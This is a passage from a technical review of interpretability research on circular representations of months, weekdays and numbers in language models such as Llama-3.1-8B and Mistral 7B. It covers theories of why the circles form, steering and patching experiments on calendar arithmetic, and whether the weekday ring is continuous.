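When the vectors for two words overlap, the presence of one word produces a false signal for the other. This is usually a nuisance, but it can help when the words tend to appear together. From "Christmas" alone, the autoencoder rebuilt the word with a strength of 0.2, where 1 would be correct. In 81% of the blocks that contained "Christmas", related words such as "December" brought the value closer to 1. If all twelve months appear in a block, their contributions nearly cancel, because points spread evenly around a circle average out at its centre. A list of months therefore doesn't produce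 a false "Christmas".

This arrangement depends on how many dimensions, m, the network has. In a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle, autoencoders with fewer than 6 dimensions arranged the features in a circle. With 6 to 10 dimensions, they placed them in opposite pairs, and with 12, they gave each feature its own direction. On real text, the months also lost their structure as m grew, and they lost it sooner than the first ten Roman numerals did. Weight decay favors keeping the structure, because overlapping vectors need a total squared weight of about m, whereas keeping the words distinct needs about one unit for each word.

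The two theories differ on whether extra dimensions would remove the circle. In word2vec they don't, because the dot products still have to match the associations. An autoencoder has to rebuild each word, and overlap helps only when dimensions are scarce. Gemma 2 2B has 256,000 tokens and 2,304 dimensions, so both theories predict a circle there. Their predictions could differ for much wider models, but searches for calendar circles have so far covered only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

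Prieto and colleagues obtained ordered circles again from a second collection of web text, and from a two-layer transformer trained to report which words had already appeared. They point out that circles in networks trained on modular addition must have another cause, because each pair of numbers occurs only once in that data, which leaves no correlations to copy. Those networks form circles because the task needs sines and cosines. You can't tell from the shape alone whether a circle in a language model came from correlations in the data or from the needs of the task.

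### Distance along the curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, begin with the concept and leave the text aside. They assume that a concept comes with distances, such as the number of days between two dates. They then make two assumptions about how a model represents it:

- Each value of the concept has its own vector of length 1, which changes continuously as the value changes.
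- For nearby values, the cosine similarity of their vectors is a decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values.

Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. A vector's similarity with itself is 1, so g(0) = 1, and for a small step c ≈ 1 + g′(0)d². The length of the step is then

√(−2g′(0)) × d

Adding up many small steps shows that the length of any path along the curve is proportional to the length of the corresponding path through the concept. A researcher could then measure the interval between two dates by measuring the length of the curve between them, even if it bends through many dimensions.

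Modell and colleagues tested this on vectors for every date of the year from OpenAI's text-embedding-large-3. The dates formed a loop, and distances along it correlated with calendar distances at 0.97. This fills a gap left by the tests on EmbeddingGemma, which covered only states. The evidence for a colour wheel was weaker.

They also re-examined the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, using the cluster in which Engels and colleagues had reported a ring. Position along the curve matched the order of the years with a rank correlation above 0.99. On a closed ring, 1999 would be next to 1900 and the match would be much worse, so the years probably form an open curve, as they do in Wikipedia embeddings.

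However, recent years were further apart than earlier ones, which conflicts with strict translation symmetry. The fit improved to a correlation of 0.99 when the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. They chose this scale after the simpler one had failed, so it needs testing on other models. The date and colour results also required projecting onto a few principal components first, because the other components contained structure that the simple distances didn't explain.

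The day and month rings in Mistral 7B bend through a third dimension, which the original two-dimensional plots hid. Modell and colleagues suggest that the bending is useful, because layers process activations largely through linear maps, and a linear map can compute more functions of the date from a curve that occupies more dimensions. The co-occurrence theory explains the bends as waves that complete two cycles around the ring, without assuming that they are useful. Both explanations could be right, and neither study tests one against the other.

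### What the accounts leave unexplained

All three accounts link similarity between vectors to closeness in the calendar, but each leaves something different unexplained. Modell and colleagues don't say where a model gets its distances, although co-occurrence could supply them. Prieto and colleagues have no complete rule for when a network will overlap its features or separate them. The proof by Karkada and colleagues applies to models with one fixed vector per word. A language model changes its vectors from layer to layer, so their theory can't describe how "May" moves towards the month circle in Gemma when the prompt makes its meaning clear.

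Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how much each head attends, on average, from one token to another across a corpus. They then used these averages and the model's own MLPs to predict how the average vector for each token changes through the layers. The method worked on models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B and predicted these changes better than an alternative built from co-occurrence. But average attention was strongly correlated with co-occurrence, which may be why simple counts predict so much.

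The influence of corpus averages also seems to weaken during training. Early in the training of three Pythia models, Adler and colleagues could replace every attention head with its average without changing the loss. Later in training, the same replacement raised the loss, as the models came to depend more on the particular context.

### Shared text and shared algorithms

If co-occurrence is the main cause, circles recur because developers train models on similar text, and models can have the same circle without calculating in the same way. Word2vec embeddings contain a month circle but do no calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 has one and answers calendar problems at chance level, while Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds in base 10 despite having one. In that case, an unfamiliar model's training text should predict whether it has a month circle better than its architecture does.

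The account also predicts where circles should change or weaken. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and tests it on the chords in Bach's chorales. Transposing or inverting chords leaves their co-occurrence roughly unchanged, and this symmetry captured 82% of the structure in the chord statistics. The study uses the symmetry to derive the circle of fifths that earlier researchers had found in learned chord embeddings.

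The Islamic calendar would be a harder test. Its year is about 11 days shorter than the solar year, so its months drift through the seasons and aren't consistently associated with words such as "snow". Any circle they form would have to come from months appearing near one another and from words tied to a particular month, such as "fasting" for Ramadan. Weekdays may be similar, since fewer words vary strongly with the day of the week. Deleting the weekday pairs from the Wikipedia table would show whether the weekday circle is more fragile than the month circle, but Karkada and colleagues deleted only the month pairs.

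Existing work on other calendars doesn't settle this question. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) found that most models did poorly on the harder Japanese-calendar tasks, but it examined only their answers. It also notes that only one of the available Japanese-centred models had public training data. Researchers need that data to count the associations the theory depends on.

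Languages differ in how they name months as well as in how much text they have. Chinese month names use numbers, so "January" is literally "one-month". A tokeniser that splits off the number could lead a model to represent the months more like a number line than a circle. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* found that, in languages with little training data, splitting dates into fragments was the best predictor of failure on date problems, though it didn't examine circles.

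There is direct evidence that tokenisers can alter the geometry of models' representations of time. Gemma 2 2B's tokeniser splits years into single digits, and Karkada and colleagues found that the model had similar vectors for years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, which are alike only in spelling.

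## Do language models calculate with these circles?

A month circle can come from the statistics of text alone, so finding one in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues edited them in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models were running, and concluded that both models use them for calendar arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues then traced how the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B does the addition. It uses the circles for numbers, which have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than the circles for days or months.

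### Moving a day around its circle

If a model uses the circle to identify the starting day in "Two days from Monday is", then moving the point from Monday's position to Friday's should change the answer from Wednesday to Sunday. Engels and colleagues tested this layer by layer, in three steps.

1. They took the activations at the starting day in all 49 prompts, reduced each one to its first five principal components, and fitted a circular probe to these.

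2. They ran the probe backwards to find the change that would put the point exactly at Friday's position.

3. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts.

As a formula, this is

new activation = average activation + WᵀP⁺(new position − average position)

where W contains the five component directions and P⁺, the pseudoinverse of the probe, turns a point in the plane back into five components.

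Step 3 is needed because other parts of the activation may also identify the day, and they would still indicate Monday. The researchers used only Friday's calculated position, not an activation from a real Friday prompt, so that they introduced no other information about Friday.

They scored each attempt by subtracting the new answer's logit from the old answer's. A negative score means the model now prefers the new answer. Moving every starting day to each of the six others gave 294 attempts per layer, and doing the same with months gave 1,584.

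In the early layers of both models, moving the point had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components, but that comparison isn't quite fair, because replacing the components left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the rest could still indicate the old day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the prompt, so later changes at the day's original position no longer have much effect on the answer.

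The researchers also tried positions that the model wouldn't normally produce. At layer 5 of Mistral, they placed the point at 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre, from zero to twice the circle's radius, and recorded the model's top answer each time. They concluded that the angle encodes the day.

### Using the plane from the autoencoder

The researchers derived the plane in these tests from the same calendar prompts they used to test it. They could check it independently at Mistral's layer 8, where the SAE had already identified a weekday plane from general text. They fitted a second probe inside that plane, then tried both layer-8 probes on nearby layers.

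| Probe fitted at layer 8 | Score at layer 8 | Score at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| In the five principal components | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| In the SAE plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

A score of −2.58 means the new answer is about 13 times as likely as the old one, and −2.01 means it is about 7 times as likely, so the SAE plane was slightly worse at its own layer. Two layers earlier, the SAE plane still worked, but the other probe had no useful effect.

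One possible reason is that the principal components came from 49 similar prompts at a single layer, so they may include directions that matter only in that setting. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE found a truer feature, or at least a more robust one. The evidence comes from one task in one model, but it is a reason to prefer a plane found in varied text when a probe has to work in more than one setting.

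### Why this doesn't settle the algorithm

These experiments show that the models get the starting day from the circle, but not how they calculate the answer from it. To add two days to Friday, a model could rotate the point two steps around the circle to Sunday, or it could use the angle to look up a number for Friday, add 2, and turn the result back into a day. Moving the point from Monday to Friday would change the answer to Sunday in both cases.

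Engels and colleagues examined the last token of the prompt to find out how the models produce the answer. PCA showed no circle for the answer there. They then used regression to remove everything in Mistral's layer 25 activations that depended on the starting day alone or the duration alone. PCA on the remainder showed a clear circle, with the answers in calendar order.

They took this as a hint that the later MLPs might be carrying out a rotation, such as the clock algorithm, but they didn't test this by moving the answer's point around its circle. They also argued that attention heads before layer 25 only copy the inputs, because adding the answer to the starting value and duration explained almost no more of the variation in the heads' outputs. Their figures contain exceptions. For one head in layer 19, on the months task, adding the answer raised the share of variation explained from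 40% to 66%.

### From August to 14 to February

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and 24-hour times. The durations ran up to two full cycles, such as 24 months or 14 days. They also gave the model ordinary addition problems with two numbers from 1 to 100.

The main tool was the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that replaces one part of a calculation with the corresponding part from another prompt. For example, transferring only the starting month from "six months after October" to "two months after April" should make the model answer December, two months after October.

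This requires knowing which part of the activation contains the starting month. The researchers found it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a small set of directions R for which the exchange has the intended effect:

patched activation = h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

Here h is the original activation and h′ is the one from the other prompt. Only the part of h along the learned directions changes. Eight directions out of 4,096 were enough for months and weekdays, while hours and addition took up to 16.

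The researchers applied DAS at the last token, before and after the MLP in each layer. The table shows how often the exchange produced the intended answer at layer 18. In the addition row, the two numbers replace the starting value and duration.

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Duration, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
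| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 points after this MLP. The MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs into a result, and it does so at the same layer in all four tasks.

The weekday figures probably overstate how well the learned directions would work on new prompts. Llama answered only about 70 of the 98 weekday prompts correctly, and the researchers drew all 4,096 training and test pairs from those 70 or so, so both prompts in a new test pair could already have appeared in training. The patches between different tasks are a stronger test.

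If Llama calculated by rotating around the calendar, there should be a circle for the answer at the last token in layer 18. The researchers looked for one with the same kind of circular probe that Engels and colleagues had used. They found a circle at the starting day or month throughout the layers, but they didn't reliably find one for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the inputs had been combined.

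### Patching between sums and months

If "six months after August" and "6+8=" both lead a model to represent 14 internally, the two representations should be interchangeable. Feucht and colleagues tested this in both directions.

Researchers first patched the result of a sum into calendar prompts. A 14 from "6+8=" should make any month question come out as February, because the 14th month, counting from January, is February of the next year. At layer 18, these patches produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar tasks. For months, the success rate was about as high as the model's normal accuracy.

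They then patched calendar results into sums. With a patch from "six months after August", a prompt such as "3+5=" should give 14. Over 60% of the patches from month prompts produced either the predicted sum or a number exactly 100 higher. The researchers suggest that these "echoes", such as 114 instead of 14, occur because calendar questions never require the model to keep track of hundreds.

A rotation around the year is hard to reconcile with two results from these patches. "Two months after January" and "twelve months after March" both lead to March, so they would end at the same point on a circle of 12 months, but when patched into a sum, they gave different numbers, 3 and 15. The patches also never made the model more likely to name a month, so they transferred a number at layer 18.

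The patches also helped show where the model goes wrong. Llama gives the wrong month for "twenty months after October", but patching its result into an addition problem can reveal the correct total, 30. For month prompts the model answered incorrectly, 63% of patches recovered the correct total. In those cases the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

### Adding on the number circles

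The model stores the layer-18 sum on circles. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition to find Fourier features, and the clearest features had periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same probes found circles in the month, weekday and hour prompts, though they had not been trained on any of these tasks.

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the study published by Goodfire, the interpretability company involved in it, uses 6 + 8 as an example. On the circle with period 10, 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. These angles add up to 504 degrees, and subtracting a full turn leaves 144, the position of 4. The circle with period 5 also gives 4, and the circle with period 2 gives 0, which means the sum is even.

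14 and 4 have the same position on each of these three circles, and reading the sum as 4 would give April. On the circle with period 20, 14 is at 252 degrees and 4 is directly opposite, at 72 degrees. Circles with longer periods separate 4 from larger sums, such as 24.

To test whether the model uses these circles, the researchers moved the points on the circles for several periods at once. The sum for "four months after March" is 7, so setting the circles to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, the edits had the intended effect in all four tasks, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size. The results also varied between prompts. The edits mostly worked for "seven months after January" but mostly failed for "three months after January".

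Goodfire admits that the enlargement leaves the story "compelling, but incomplete". Making activations ten times larger than normal along these directions can show that later layers are able to read the circles, but it is weaker evidence of what the model does when left alone. Removing parts of the model is more informative here because it shows what the model loses without them.

### The 28 neurons

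Feucht and colleagues searched the layer-18 MLP for neurons whose outputs lie largely along the directions that DAS had found for the sum. They chose the cut-off by eye and ended up with 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP. They then set these neurons to zero, or set all the others in the same MLP to zero. These are the results for durations of up to one cycle:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Chance |
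|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

Losing 28 neurons did far more damage than losing the thousands of others in that MLP. But accuracy on the calendar tasks was still three to twelve times chance, so Llama must have some other way to reach many of the answers.

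Removing the 28 neurons also reduced accuracy on all six reworded versions of the calendar questions, though accuracy on some of these was low even before the removal. It was only 18.8% on the question about the month in which a pregnant woman would give birth. On a question about the time of a flight, keeping only the 28 neurons gave slightly lower accuracy (20.3%) than removing them (23.0%).

The neurons fall into groups by period. To add on a circle, a network has to multiply one input by another. Nanda and colleagues' small transformer did this with attention. Llama's MLP can do it without attention, because each neuron calculates two quantities, the gate and up activations, and multiplies them after applying a mildly nonlinear function to the gate.

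For example, one neuron with period 5 has a gate that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5. Its up activation responds when the duration leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, as 6 and 11 do. The product of the gate and up activations is large only when both conditions hold, so the sum of the hour and duration also leaves a remainder of 1. Other neurons with period 5 respond to other combinations, and their outputs add up to a point near the correct angle. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons divide the inputs this way.

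The two neurons with period 2 detect whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers removed just these two, the model gave more probability to the answers on either side of the correct one. This helps explain why a model would use short periods, which separate neighbouring numbers that nearly coincide on the circle with period 100.

Llama therefore does something quite similar to the clock algorithm within each number circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark had already proposed that language models use this algorithm to add numbers. They also describe a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which models rely on many heuristics in individual neurons instead of one algorithm. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a neuron that responds to numbers one more than a multiple of 5 looks like a heuristic on its own, but a group of such neurons can carry out a rotation.

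### How Llama numbers the weekdays

The weekday findings are less tidy than those for months, perhaps because days have no standard numbers. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday results into sums, the totals came out 4 too high, as though Monday were 5 instead of 1. Steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0, which they couldn't fully explain.

The two numberings may be compatible, because the weekday task relies mainly on periods of 2, 5 and 10, which encode only the last digit. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10 and the following Friday is 16, so the last digits from Saturday to Friday are 0 to 6.

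A model that had only the last digit of the sum would sometimes confuse two days, because sums that differ by 10 have the same last digit but lead to different weekdays. It could correctly answer at most 45 of the 49 questions with durations of up to a week. Llama got exactly 45 right, though that may be a coincidence. Whatever the numbering, removing the 28 neurons showed that they matter for weekdays too.

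### Do mistakes reveal the method?

A circle has no first month, so a model that rotated around the year should find "two months after December" as easy as "two months after May". For a model that adds first, questions that run past December need an extra step. Feucht and colleagues found a large difference of this kind:

| Task | Correct when the answer falls in the same cycle | Correct when it runs into a later cycle |
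|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

The comparison is suggestive, but the second column includes durations of up to two cycles, which are harder for other reasons. Even with month durations of 12 or less, Llama-3.1-8B got only about two-thirds of the questions that ran past December right. In contrast, Engels and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B got 77 of the 78 such questions right, though they used another prompt and a score that considered only the names of months. Good performance on these questions doesn't prove that a model rotates, because a model that adds and then converts perfectly would also make no extra mistakes at the end of the year.

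Mistral's mistakes follow another pattern. In the same test, 13 of its 19 wrong months came from durations of seven or eleven. Six of the 19 didn't involve the end of the year. For example, it answered April for four months from January. Llama-3.1-8B made no mistakes of that kind. Mistral may use another method, or it may use the same one and misread some of the number words. The answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

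### How the two studies fit together

The two studies changed different parts of the calculation. Engels and colleagues moved the point on the circle at the starting day's token, in early layers, where the circle encodes the day. Feucht and colleagues examined the last token, where the duration arrives at about layer 15 and the starting day at about layer 18. The MLP at layer 18 then forms the sum on the number circles, and a calendar circle for the answer becomes readable only from layers 22 to 25.

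This also helps explain why Engels and colleagues saw the answer appear later, at around layers 20 to 25. They used regressions to look for the final day or month, so they could easily miss a 14 that the model hadn't yet converted to February.

Still, the calendar circle may have a further role. Nobody has worked out how Llama converts 14 into February, and the late circle could be part of that step or a product of it. Feucht and colleagues also tested only questions that count forwards. A model might use another method to work out which month comes four months before July, or how many months lie between July and September.

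### What about other models?

The detailed account covers only Llama-3.1-8B, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models use the same mechanism. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the calendar result in another model. Gupta and colleagues cite the result as evidence that a model can have a circle without computing with it, but they don't repeat the test in their own experiments.

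*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) found a separate circle for each decimal digit of a number in both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Moving a digit five places around its circle often changed the number as intended. Mistral therefore has at least some of the parts it needs to add in base 10, but we don't know whether it adds this way when asked about weekdays.

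The closest test in another model used plain arithmetic. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) applied DAS to addition and subtraction in Gemma4-12B-it, a Google model that accepts text and images, and found 22 directions that control the answer at layer 43 of 48. The 11 directions closest to Fourier features recovered only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B.

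This large gap doesn't necessarily mean that Gemma adds differently from Llama. Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, whereas Llama has a single token for each number up to 999. Nine of Gemma's 22 directions are involved in choosing the next digit, so some of the difference could come from how Gemma prepares its output. A test in Gemma's middle layers, nearer to where the sum forms, would be a better comparison with layer 18 of Llama.

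Finding the same shape in two models doesn't yet show that they use the same algorithm. A researcher can change the starting day in Mistral by moving its point on the weekday circle. But the circle is no reason to expect Mistral to have counterparts to Llama's 28 neurons, or to form the sum at layer 18.

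## Is the weekday circle continuous, or seven separate states?

The days of the week give only seven points on the circle, so researchers usually fill in the rest by averaging the activations for each day and fitting a spline, a smooth curve that passes through all seven averages. The spline has a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday whether or not the model ever produces an activation there.

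Whether the circle is continuous matters to anyone who tests a tool on it. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts inside a model, samples points from the shape a method has found, including points on splines between averages. It inserts each point into the model and checks whether the output is a valid value of the concept. If the model never uses the stretch between Monday and Tuesday, a point from there is a meaningless input and could produce a strange output even if the method found all seven days correctly.

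Gupta and colleagues call the circle continuous only if activations between the days occur naturally and affect the output as an in-between value should. For example, a point between Monday and Tuesday might represent late Monday evening, or doubt about which of the two days the text means.

### Evidence for a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues noted that the days in their plots formed separate clusters. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the unmodified day names. The "early" version of each day lay towards the day before, and the "late" version towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. They concluded that Mistral can place intermediate times where expected, but they relied on plots and gave no figure for how far the points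 had moved.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested how a model's output changes as they move its activation between weekdays. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", averaged the last token's activations at layer 28 for each of the seven correct answers, and fitted a closed spline through the averages. They then moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted steadily from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday, then to Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Bhalla and colleagues also report smooth changes when steering between averages for concepts such as colour and temperature.

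To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the seven average output distributions. The outputs' total deviation from this curve was 0.34 when the researchers steered along the activation curve and 0.93 when they steered in a straight line. The comparison isn't quite even, because they replaced the whole activation on the straight path but only 64 principal components on the curved one.

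The researchers also worked backwards, picking output distributions along the second curve, including mixtures of two days, and searching for activations that would produce them. These activations followed the curve through the day averages (R² of 0.77) better than a straight line did (0.42). So if you want Llama's output to be split between Monday and Tuesday, a point near the curve is a good place to put its activation. That doesn't show that Llama's activations ever land there without intervention, since both curves pass through seven averages and the researchers interpolated everything else. Goodfire's *Manifold Steering*, an account of the same work, describes the outputs as seven clusters in a rough circle.

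### Steering from an early layer

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues published the most direct test so far. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and GPT-2 XL, they fitted a closed spline through the day averages from their 20 sentence templates. They worked in the full activation space, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues had used 64 principal components. They steered with the formula

new activation = old activation + ring(u) − average for the prompt's own day

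where u is the position on the ring, from 0 to 1. If Monday is at 0, then Tuesday is at 1/7. For a sentence about Monday, u = 0 changes nothing, u = 1/7 adds the usual difference between Tuesday and Monday, and u = 1/14 is halfway.

The researchers moved around Llama's ring in equal steps at layer 2, at the weekday's token, and recorded the next-token probabilities at the end of the sentence. The probabilities barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, so the response looked like a staircase. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response. When the researchers tracked the effect of the layer 2 edits through layers 3 to 31, they found that the staircase became more pronounced along the way. It therefore develops inside the network, not only in the final conversion to probabilities.

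Similar staircases appear with inputs other than weekdays. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) blended the activations of pairs of prompts after the first layer of Qwen2 and OLMo models. As the blend shifted from "The house at the end of the street was very" to "The house at the end of the street was in", the output barely changed at first, then changed abruptly, then barely changed again. They call the flat parts stable regions. Networks with random weights don't have these regions, and the boundaries between them sharpen during training.

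In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that the jump in GPT-2 Large gets sharper as more layers separate the edit from the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the flat parts, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. On this account, edits at layer 2 should produce a staircase, and edits at layer 28, where only a few layers remain, should produce a smoother slope. The smooth result of Wurgaft and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that the underlying representation is continuous.

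### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues also mapped the model's sensitivity on and around the ring. They used the Jacobian, a table of slopes showing how much each number in the layer 28 activation changes per small change in each number in the layer 2 activation. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, measures sensitivity in all directions at once. They calculated this norm at 56 positions around the ring and 17 distances from the centre.

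Llama's sensitivity map had seven minima, one at each day. Low values also extended in a line inwards and outwards from each day, which gave the paper its title, *Spokes, not a Ring*. Gupta and colleagues take low sensitivity as a sign that the model naturally produces an activation, because earlier studies found natural activations in stable regions.

The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them:

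| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction off the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The effect is large only along the ring. Moving from one day to the next has to change the output somewhere, and in Llama and Mistral most of the change happens in the gaps between days. The other rows are more relevant to whether the gaps are unnatural places, but in Llama their values differ from 1 by only 9 to 14%. GPT-2 XL has a weak staircase and no spokes.

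Each day has its own token, which amplifies the discrete pattern in the output but doesn't fully explain it. In Llama, setting the logits of 14 weekday tokens (each day with and without a leading space) to minus infinity, which gives them zero probability, shrank the signal considerably but left the seven peaks. Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same peaks. The tokens with the most regular sevenfold pattern weren't day names, and their output vectors were no closer to those of the day names than random tokens' were.

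### Does anything lie between Monday and Tuesday?

The case for seven separate states would be weaker if ordinary text produced activations between the days. Gupta and colleagues looked for such activations in Llama, starting with sentences that pair a day with a clock time. Early times shifted the activation towards the day before and late times towards the day after, as Engels and colleagues had seen in Mistral. But the largest shift was 6.30 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If time were spaced evenly around the circle, with noon at the day's own position, 11 p.m. would be about 24 degrees further on. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane.

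Small shifts could still matter to the model, so the researchers steered Llama on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour it predicted. Moving the weekday up to halfway towards its neighbour changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Edits of the same size along the part of the late-minus-early difference that doesn't follow the ring moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama therefore does represent the time of day at the weekday's token, but not along the ring.

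The next test used 6,720 prompts expressing uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the wording became more balanced, the activations moved inwards along one day's spoke rather than around the ring towards the other day. At an even split, they were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence firmly favoured one day. When the sentence favoured the other day, most of them lined up with that day's spoke. Five other ways of expressing doubt, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern.

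This test is weakest for neighbouring days, because their two spokes are so close together that the clusters don't separate cleanly, and the gap between neighbours is the region in dispute. However, a result from Wurgaft and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. In Llama 3.1 70B, they made weekday questions harder by adding up to 20 days, and the averages for the harder questions formed further circles, stacked in a rough cylinder. Greater uncertainty moved the averages from one circle to another, in a direction separate from the order of the days.

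Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked for activations in the gaps between days, using their 49,678 web excerpts. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane and analysed the remaining 32,799. The gaps looked well filled at first, because activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart.

To find out why, they replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. This removes any shift the context applies equally to all seven days, but not a rotation, which moves days on opposite sides of the ring in opposite directions. After the subtraction, the scatter fell to 0.23 and the activations formed seven clear clusters, so the context had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

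The excerpts don't adequately test phrases like "Monday night". English usually puts "night" or "morning" after the day, and these models process text from left to right, so the activation at "Monday" can't reflect the word that follows. The weekday is much harder to read from the activations at later tokens, so these phrases would need a separate test.

### What remains in dispute

The measurements conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. In the weekday questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used, two circles can be steered, one for the starting day, at the weekday's own token, and one for the answer, at the last token. When Gupta and colleagues tried both on the same prompts, steering the starting day at layer 2 gave a stepwise change, and steering the answer at layer 28 gave a smooth one. The wording of the prompts made little difference, since the contrast along the ring was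 3.56 on these questions and 3.71 on the sentence templates.

The effects of layer and token are harder to separate. On these questions, steering the starting day produced the right answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22. Steering the answer's position never worked before layer 18. Comparing layer 2 with layer 28 therefore also compares two different circles, one for the starting day and one for the answer, and the answer circle could be more continuous. One test would be to collect questions on which Llama gives similar probabilities to Wednesday and Thursday, and check whether the individual activations fall between the averages for those two days.

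Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows what causes stable regions or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. Heimersheim is also an author of both earlier studies of stable regions, so the support for this reading isn't fully independent. Gupta and colleagues haven't applied their test to a continuous concept, such as colour. If colours gave a staircase too, the steps would be little evidence of anything specific to weekdays.

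The searches for natural activations don't depend on that reading, and they are the better evidence. They found none that regularly fall in the gaps on Llama's ring. Gupta and colleagues report only the sensitivity results for Mistral, the model in which Engels and colleagues saw the early and late shifts.

### What seven points are enough for

The weekday circle can serve as a landmark because the correct answers for its seven days are known. A researcher can check whether a method finds the right plane and puts the days in calendar order without knowing what lies between them on the circle. A test that swaps Monday for Friday doesn't require that knowledge either, because it starts and ends at a real day.

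The web excerpts suggest collecting the seven points by putting each day into the same sentence, then subtracting the average of the seven activations from each one. Otherwise, differences between sentences could be mistaken for movement around the circle.

Stable regions make swap tests less precise, though. If the output hardly changes near Friday, a tool that puts the activation a few degrees off will probably still produce the right answer. To measure the tool's accuracy, a tester should check the activation's position as well as the model's output.

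Outputs from halfway between two days shouldn't count for or against a tool. The dates of the year would be a better test of smooth steering, since they are 365 real points about one degree apart. But the evidence for a loop of dates comes from embedding models, so someone would first have to find such a loop in a model that generates text.

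## How can a real circle be told from an artefact of the analysis?

A plot of the seven weekdays in calendar order can be strong evidence of a circle or almost none, depending on how the researcher chose the plane. PCA finds planes without using the labels, so calendar order would be unlikely to appear in one of them by chance. But researchers train a circular probe to put the days in that order, and with enough dimensions the training succeeds whatever the activations look like.

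### The odds of calendar order by luck

Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 6!/2 = 360 orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same. Twelve months can be arranged in 11!/2 = 19,958,400 orders. If the labels had nothing to do with the positions, every order would be equally likely, so a single plane would show the days in calendar order about once in 360 times and the months about once in 20 million.

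Researchers usually look at more than one plane, though. With K independent planes, the chance that at least one shows the days in order is 1 − (1 − 1/360)^K.

| Search | Planes | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
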